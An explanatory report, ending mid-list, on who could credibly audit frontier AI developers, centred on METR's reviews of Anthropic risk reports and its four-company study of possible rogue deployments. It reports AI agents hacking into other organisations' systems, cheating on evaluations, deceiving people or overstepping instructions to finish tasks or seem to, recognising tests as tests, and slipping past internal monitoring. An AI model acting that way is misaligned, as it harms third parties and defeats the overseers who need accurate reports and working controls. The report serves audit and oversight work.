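# Who could credibly audit frontier AI developers' safety practices

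## What must an auditor of a frontier AI developer be able to do?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. They commonly publish safety frameworks, which state which dangerous capabilities they test their models for and what safeguards they then apply. A framework might promise, for instance, that once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company will not release it until filters block that help. Outsiders cannot see whether the company ran the test, how hard it tried, or whether the filters work, because the evidence is on the company's own computers.

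Other industries deal with this kind of problem through audits, in which an outside body examines confidential evidence and publishes a conclusion that others can use. The candidates to do this for AI include small nonprofits that specialise in testing models, the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), consultancies, certification firms, government testing institutes, and universities. Their strengths differ so much that choosing among them depends on exactly what the auditor must do.

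### What counts as an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the auditor, who must come from outside the company, two jobs. One is to check rigorously whether what a developer claims about safety and security is true. The other is to judge how well the developer's systems and conduct meet the standards that apply to them. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper uses "frontier" to mean general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the state of the art.

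An auditor must do more than verify a company's claims, because verification alone would reward a company for promising little. A developer whose framework commits it to one weak test can run that test faithfully and have every claim confirmed. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want auditors to measure a company's practices against applicable regulations, industry best practice and its own stated policies.

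An evaluation is a test or analysis of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well a safeguard works. It may show that a model cannot plan a cyberattack, but not that the company released the version it tested. Verification means checking whether one specific claim is true. An auditor uses both to reach a conclusion about the developer. Certification is an outside body's formal statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. Accreditation is a higher body's formal finding that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial.

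The affiliations listed in *Frontier AI Auditing* include METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, and UL Solutions, a product-testing and certification company. Organisations like these could end up doing the audits the paper recommends, which matters to how one reads it. None of the affiliations is a frontier developer, and the paper notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Its definitions are still useful, and they set a demanding standard for the authors' own employers.

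### The five tasks

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security failures, and social effects such as addiction to AI. To choose an auditor, it is more useful to sort the work by the skill it requires, which gives five tasks.

The auditor's most familiar task is checking that the company followed the procedures it promised. If a framework requires a named executive to approve the test results before a release, the auditor asks for the dated approval, compares it with the release date and interviews the people involved. This takes ordinary audit skills, such as sampling records, tracing a decision back to its paperwork and noticing when a document seems to have been written after the event. An experienced auditor with a modest knowledge of machine learning could do much of it, but some of the evidence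 is more specialised. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access not only to governance records and staff interviews but also to information on how the company allocates its computing power. An auditor needs some familiarity with model training to spot in those figures a large training run that the safety team never reviewed.

Testing information security requires a different set of skills. A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The auditor has to find out who can reach those files, try to reach them without permission, and judge whether the company would notice. Penetration testers, who break into clients' systems at their request, do similar work for many kinds of business. At a frontier developer, however, the intruder may be an AI system. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed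 incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The auditor must therefore also check whether AI systems can get out of the developer's own computer systems.

A third task is to repeat or review the company's tests of dangerous capabilities. A high score shows that the model can do the thing in question, but a low score may only mean that the tester gave it poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools. To find out whether a low score reflects a real limit, an auditor needs machine-learning engineers who can get the model's best performance and people who know what real misuse involves, such as biologists and professional hackers. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be free to set their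 own metrics instead of validating those the company has picked. They also want auditors to protect construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure) and ecological validity (whether its result carries over to real conditions). An auditor who can only confirm that a test took place cannot assess either kind of validity.

Judging evidence about alignment and safeguards is harder still. Alignment is the degree to which a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. A model may behave well in a test because it is well aligned, or because the set-up reveals that it is a test. The auditor therefore has to weigh indirect evidence, such as transcripts from contrived situations, the reasoning a model writes before answering, and measurements of its internal activity. Safeguards are somewhat easier to examine because an auditor can attack a filter and count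 the successes, but two weeks of failed attacks are weak evidence that the filter would withstand an opponent who has a year. This work requires current research experience, and somebody who last did it three years ago would struggle.

Finally, an auditor has to judge whether the company's overall argument about risk holds together. Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot do serious harm, that its safeguards would stop the model if it could, and that its monitoring would catch whatever the safeguards missed. Each claim might pass inspection and the conclusion could still be wrong, perhaps because the monitoring covers the public product but not the copy that the company's own engineers use. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for mistakes in which someone examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole. In their view, risk emerges from the interaction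 of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, and a model can cause harm even if it is never released to the public. An auditor needs people who have assessed risk across whole organisations and can also read the technical evidence, and few professions train people in both.

How much an auditor can conclude also depends on what the company lets it see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, where "assurance" means justified confidence that a claim is true. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system's properties. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any materially significant deception by the company. The paper puts the best current practice at the first level and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.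 That level would involve more access, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller assessment of company-wide risk. The third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so even an ideal auditor starting now would have to take some things on trust.

### Four tests for a candidate

The first test of any candidate auditor is technical competence at the particular task, because skill in one of the five tasks is weak evidence of skill in another. Brundage and colleagues ask for deep expertise across AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, but accept that a single organisation may need to bring in others to cover all four.

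An auditor is independent if it has no financial, commercial, personal or contractual ties that could bias its findings. Independence matters more in an audit than in published research because other scientists can repeat a flawed experiment, but nobody outside the company can repeat an audit that rests on confidential records. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards including mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

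An auditor must also be able to keep secrets. Deep access can include access to model internals and training processes, which competitors and foreign governments would like to have, and working knowledge of how to defeat a safeguard. A leak from an auditor could do more damage than the failure the auditor was looking for. One arrangement that Brundage and colleagues borrow from other fields is to show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. This protects the material, but the rest of the team must rely on what their colleagues tell them.

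Scale is the capacity to audit every frontier developer as often as necessary. There are few such developers, but they change their models and the surrounding software all the time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They envision periodic deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, further reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between. To keep to that schedule, an auditor needs a standing team for each client.

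An auditor could pass one test and still fail another. For example, a group of twenty researchers who have spent years studying deceptive behaviour in AI models might be the best people to judge a developer's evidence on alignment. But if one audit occupied fifteen of them for three months, they could not serve six companies, so they would fail on scale. Hiring quickly would ease that problem but might create another, because many people with the right skills have probably worked for the developers, and a strict cooling-off rule would exclude them for a time.

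### The White House Accord

Before the autumn of 2026, developers had wide discretion over outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that companies usually gave outsiders non-public access under bespoke contracts, whose terms the public rarely saw, and could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly as much access as an employee. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence.) Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, Hindustan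 Times reported.

The accord is one page long. Its text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
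2. An internal team to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. A partnership with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company remedies what they find.

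The third layer made the choice of auditor a practical matter, but its phrase "operating as intended" is ambiguous. It could mean only that a monitoring system is switched on and sends its alerts to the right people, which a competent auditor of records could confirm. It could also mean that the system catches the behaviour its designers built it to catch, and an auditor would need the skills of the third and fourth tasks to establish that. Neither reading clearly covers whether the company set out to do enough, so the accord's audit is narrower in that respect than the one Brundage and colleagues define.

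The accord does not settle who may do the work either. State and EU laws may set requirements for auditors, but the accord itself contains no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or reporting requirements, as an analysis in the National Law Review notes. It does not provide for governments to select or approve auditors, and it does not require companies to publish the reports. The analysis calls these omissions understandable in a short voluntary agreement, but also the framework's principal weakness. On this view, a company that selects and pays its own evaluator may still get a meaningful review, but the review's credibility will depend on its scope and on the safeguards for the evaluator's independence. The accord also leaves open what the board committee must do if the auditor reports something serious.

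The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the document specifies no single testing method and no common government-appointed auditor. Unless someone else sets the criteria for their audits, the companies will have substantial influence over them. The pact also has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026); Trump described it as "morally binding". The text says that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

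The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, citing a White House statement, reported that the companies later met with the administration's AI task force and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has settled the minimum standards for the controls being audited. The White House statement also refers only to an "external auditor", whereas the accord uses "auditor or evaluator", which clearly allows an organisation that tests models but has never audited a company. It is unclear whether the shorter phrase reflects a preference for conventional audit firms or is just loose drafting.

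## What have the evaluation nonprofits shown they can do?

Small research groups have done much of the outside testing of frontier models. Of these groups, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, does the work closest to auditing. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. METR measures what AI models can do on their own. Its *Progress Report* (2025) also lists work on assessing the near-term risk that developers lose control of their models and on measuring how well automated systems monitor AI behaviour. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

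Four other groups have narrower specialities. Apollo Research, which started as a nonprofit in London in 2023, tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, works on safeguards that would hold even if a model tried to defeat them. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for searching records of AI behaviour and studying what happens inside models. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with pandemics and biological weapons, tests whether models can give expert help with laboratory work on viruses.

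METR's record is the most useful because it has repeatedly reviewed a developer's written argument about the developer's own risks, with access to confidential material. That record is weaker evidence of what the other four nonprofits can do, because their skills are different.

### One review from start to finish

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic drafted a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in harmful ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the data that will train its successors. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for obligations that might later arise under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

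Anthropic's argument rested on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic then went through nine routes from sabotage to catastrophe and argued that each added little risk.

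METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR carried out the review. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft, marked with the passages it planned to withhold from the public. It also supplied a draft of its internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold in its framework. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and had permission to ask Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early version of the model.

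METR then asked Anthropic to confirm in writing the facts that METR's judgement would depend on. The questions in this "assurance checklist" included whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous capability, whether the model had important abilities that METR did not know about, and whether METR was seeing the model's full reasoning or only a summary. Because a company can answer wrongly, by accident or otherwise, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had managed only one interview by the time it published, and that employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's.

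The most valuable result came from a follow-up question METR asked about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4. Anthropic had first said that training put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a monitor can read that reasoning for signs of bad intent, but a model penalised for the thoughts it writes down may learn to leave out the incriminating ones. A reviewer who did not know how such models learn would have had little reason to ask for details. When METR did, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

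METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models, but it relied on them when it agreed that the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1. When METR asked about whistleblowing, Anthropic replied that it had received no sabotage-related reports of non-compliance with its framework. METR describes no separate check on that answer.

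METR graded each of Anthropic's claims on whether the report gave enough information, whether the reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. It sorted its objections into minor issues, significant issues (which create real uncertainty about a claim) and critical issues (which would probably change the main conclusion). An earlier version of the review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version contained 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical issues. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought that Opus 4 might be able to reason about bad aims without writing anything down, and might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as tests.

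The shrinking list of issues is mostly a good sign, because Anthropic corrected mistakes before they could mislead the public. But readers of the final documents see a stronger case than Anthropic first submitted, and cannot tell how much of the improvement came from METR. METR addressed this in its next review by publishing its assessments of both the original and the revised report.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

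The next review, in March 2026, concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. The revision removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR advises readers to use its review of the original report.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". One of its two major objections to the reasoning concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Anthropic had drawn reassurance from Opus 4.6's good behaviour in artificial scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as artificial. While measuring performance on its standard tasks, METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor,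 though it warned that it had not checked the two models in identical ways. It was therefore "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such tests.

METR's other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom, according to the report, believed that Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared this with the system card, the technical document that Anthropic publishes alongside a model, and found that three of the 16 had originally called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have put pressure on them, and that it could not tell how much without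 a fuller description of the process. By checking the survey result against its source, a basic audit skill, METR found a weakness in one of the report's more important pieces of evidence.

Survey evidence was again a problem in May, when METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about automated research and development (R&D). The report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no", and that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, and that it agreed only because other evidence had since appeared, including the results of its own tests. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated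 R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), updated to account for changes Anthropic planned to make, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR's willingness to fault a weak argument for a conclusion it agreed with is perhaps the best evidence of its quality as a reviewer. But it also shows how these reviews differ from a formal audit opinion. When an auditor writes "we agree," a board needs to know whether the auditor is vouching for the company's work or for a conclusion the auditor reached partly by other means.

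The reviews have varied considerably in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight", and they worked solely from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but changed no conclusions. In a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarized the result as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

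### Eleven weeks on one question

METR's largest published assignment at a single company ended a few days later. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 on a single question, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The total effort was roughly half a year of one person's work.

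METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

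Some of the supporting evidence was weaker. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, in informal Slack polls and interviews, that they were on average about 12 times as productive as normal. METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on what employees said about AI, and METR's own polls deserve the same caution.

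The finding mattered because of a promise in Anthropic's framework. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and planned to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by then. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

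METR read both the public version of Anthropic's August report and a private one. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to KSL, METR said that the public report understated the speed-up overall. Nobody outside the company could have discovered this from published material. This is the clearest case in METR's reviews of verification in the strict sense, because METR compared a public statement with the internal document behind it.

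The public has less evidence to judge from than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used its redaction right to remove a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that the details would help other developers go faster. He also promised a report on where the company stands against its framework, along with new safety and security measures, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In earlier rounds, Anthropic had responded to METR mainly by rewriting its reports. This time the criticism bears on the more consequential question of whether the company should already have been taking stronger precautions.

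### Four companies at once

Most of that work started from a document that Anthropic had written, and all of it concerned a single company. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR set its own question, which was whether AI agents inside a frontier developer could begin a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information on what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

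METR's *Progress Report* (2026) organises its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents did well at software work whose results are easy to check, and much worse where they needed strategic judgement or stealth. On motive, METR drew on published incidents, incidents that companies had reported to it privately, and cheating in its own tests. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, it found that monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. METR also reports that short exercises in which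 outside researchers worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in both companies' internal monitoring.

METR concluded that AI agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust against a serious effort by the company to find it or shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

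METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve the report. A company could also leave the pilot without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether any company besides the four that finished had started.

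METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced the pilot's design and some of its judgements about which redactions to resist. It also said that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. An auditor could defend leaving out such claims, but avoiding comparisons is harder to reconcile with an audit, because a regulator or customer will often want to know which of the four companies has the weakest monitoring.

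Even so, this is the closest METR has come to reviewing a developer as a whole. It covers models that the companies use internally and may never release, and METR can repeat it on a schedule that does not depend on product launches.

### After an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated, and its *Featured Research* lists the result, dated 26 August, as a "brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration". According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony in September about the incident and how to anticipate others like it.

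Working out how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated takes people who can read machine-written reasoning without accepting all of it at face value, and few conventional investigators have practiced this. But METR's inquiry was short, and its stated subject was the agents' conduct. An inquiry into the company would also cover who set up the evaluation, who was supposed to be watching it, and whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. A month earlier, METR had published a piece on the questions that outside investigators of such incidents should answer and the access they might need.

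Outside scrutiny can also uncover problems indirectly. In July, Anthropic announced that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

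The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When METR reviewed that model's risk report in March, it said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The January break-in happened during a test, so it does not contradict METR's statement. But it was relevant, and Anthropic could not have told METR about it because Anthropic had not found it yet. Auditors therefore need to be able to search a company's records themselves, because the company may not know about every incident.

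### How much of this is auditing?

METR used to reject the word "audit" for its work. In a 2024 statement, it wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, the OpenAI and Anthropic models it had tested, and called that work informal pilots or research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, and METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. It also lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected its results to affect whether a model was released. Its priority was to develop the science of evaluation, which governments or other auditors could then use.

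Much of that has changed. METR now publishes its conclusions, sees confidential documents, interviews staff, and tells readers when a redaction has affected its findings. It has publicly disagreed with a company about whether a model might have crossed a threshold. But the work is still voluntary, as it was in 2024. Companies decide whether to take part and what to hand over, and METR chooses its own grading scheme because there are no agreed criteria.

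Of the five tasks an auditor would face, METR is strongest at judging evidence about alignment. Only active researchers are likely to raise objections like its points about evaluation awareness and reasoning that models don't write out. METR is also good at assessing whether an argument about risk is coherent, at least for one kind of risk at a time. Its tests of dangerous capabilities are strong on autonomous work and AI research, but a review of biological risks would need specialists like those at SecureBio.

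The nonprofits have shown less on the other two tasks, information security and compliance with procedures. On security, METR has commented on Anthropic's reasoning about who can reach its model weights, which is a much weaker test than trying to reach them. On compliance, METR has caught a miscounted survey response and asked about whistleblowers. But in its reviews of Anthropic, it mostly assesses whether the company's conclusions about risk are correct, and does not check whether the company kept each commitment in its framework.

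Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 Risk Report covers three threats, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment, automated R&D, and chemical and biological weapons. METR's two published reviews of the report deal with only the first two. In the third section, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on some of its traffic for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap covered 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

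An external auditor working under the White House Accord would check whether controls are "operating as intended", so it ought to find a gap like that. It could list every route by which people reach the model and check the logs to see whether the filters ran on each one. This depends more on patience and a complete inventory than on understanding how models work. METR's staff could presumably learn to do it, but METR's published reviews of Anthropic do not show them doing it.

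## How independent are the evaluation nonprofits?

A developer can influence an outside evaluator through money, personal ties, or control over what the evaluator sees and publishes. METR has strict rules against taking developers' money. Its ties to people around Anthropic are harder to assess and have become a political issue. But the nonprofits' main weakness is that they can work inside a company only with its permission and on terms it accepts.

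### METR's money

METR declines payment for its evaluations and says it has accepted no other funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. This rule used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided that it excluded senior decision-makers and kept such gifts below half of its funding.

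METR's first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Its other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Sijbrandij Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. METR also receives government money through donations from UK AISI and payments from the European AI Office for technical advice.

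In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC (2026) compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. Still, METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the new commitments come to more than $1.4 million per person, enough for it to survive without developers' fees.

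METR accepts what it describes as "significant" free use of the developers' models. Developers charge for their models by the token, a small piece of text the model reads or writes, and an agent working on a long task can use a great many. Free tokens for testing a company's own model are hard to object to, since most auditors expect a client to provide records and a place to work. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, where they are closer to a subsidy. METR could now afford to pay for the public models it uses in research, which would remove an easy criticism of its independence.

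Apollo Research takes the opposite approach to fees. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation, and says it generally asks clients to pay the market rate. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it expects to evaluate, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a client off that client's evaluation.

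Apollo's rules would stop a developer from buying a particular result, but not from hiring someone else next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the problem to CNBC as whether an auditor would lose its business after an unfavourable report. METR has no business to lose in that sense, but it could still lose its access.

### The dispute over METR's ties

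After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, the company said it was in talks with METR. Critics soon objected. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This rules out direct payment, but Sacks's criticism also covered less direct connections.

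METR's staff connections extend well beyond Anthropic. It employs people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who led the research centre where METR began, had also worked at OpenAI. Evaluators with this background may give former colleagues the benefit of the doubt, but they may also know where to look for problems.

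The investor connection is less clear. Kevin Bass, a Substack author, made the best-known version of the claim in a post on X that drew nearly five million views. Bass claims that METR ultimately depends on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic. In his account, Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the claim but says Protos has not evaluated it.

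Other sources support parts of the story. Protos cites a Forbes report that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later put the holding at no more than 0.8% of the company, which could be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Amodei's sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving.

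There is little public evidence on whether those organisations fund METR, which is the step that matters most. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so their absence proves little. METR could answer Bass better by publishing a complete list with amounts than by making a general statement about AI companies. Its conflict-of-interest policy already commits it to disclosing unresolved conflicts in its assessments of companies, and a donor's large stake in the company under review seems an obvious one to disclose.

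METR's published work is some evidence that these ties have not made it lenient. In May, METR said publicly that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in the autumn it found that the company had understated how fast AI was speeding up its research. This does not fully answer Bass, who argues that alarming stories about AI benefit Anthropic, because on that theory a finding that Anthropic's models are unusually powerful would be good for business. But the autumn finding also suggested that Anthropic's own framework might already require stronger precautions, which is harder to see as a benefit to the company.

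METR shares an outlook with the leading AI developers, which is more likely to affect the questions it asks than the answers it reaches. Its stated mission centres on the danger that humanity loses control of AI, a worry common among the people who founded and staff those companies. A group with other concerns might have started with the effects of chatbots on vulnerable users. The shared outlook is a good reason to have more than one auditor, but it gives little reason to distrust METR's work on loss of control, the subject it knows best.

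### Working by permission

METR can refuse donations, but it needs a company's permission to get inside access. Its website labels each of its risk assessments and model evaluations as either a partnership or done without company involvement. Of the 22 items listed up to September 2026, 19 were partnerships. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

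The access a developer permits can also determine how thorough an investigation is. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack at first had only two days on site at OpenAI, and that the company later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to cover that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

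A developer can also keep control over publication. METR (2026) opened its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR was right to put this at the top, but readers still had no way to know what an unapproved version would have contained.

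By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI were both negotiating longer arrangements. Reuters reported that the companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The dispute was hard to avoid, since the information a company regards as crucial intellectual property is often relevant to the risks of its models. The two companies reached quite different agreements.

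### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

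Anthropic is sorting its outside evaluators into three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public.
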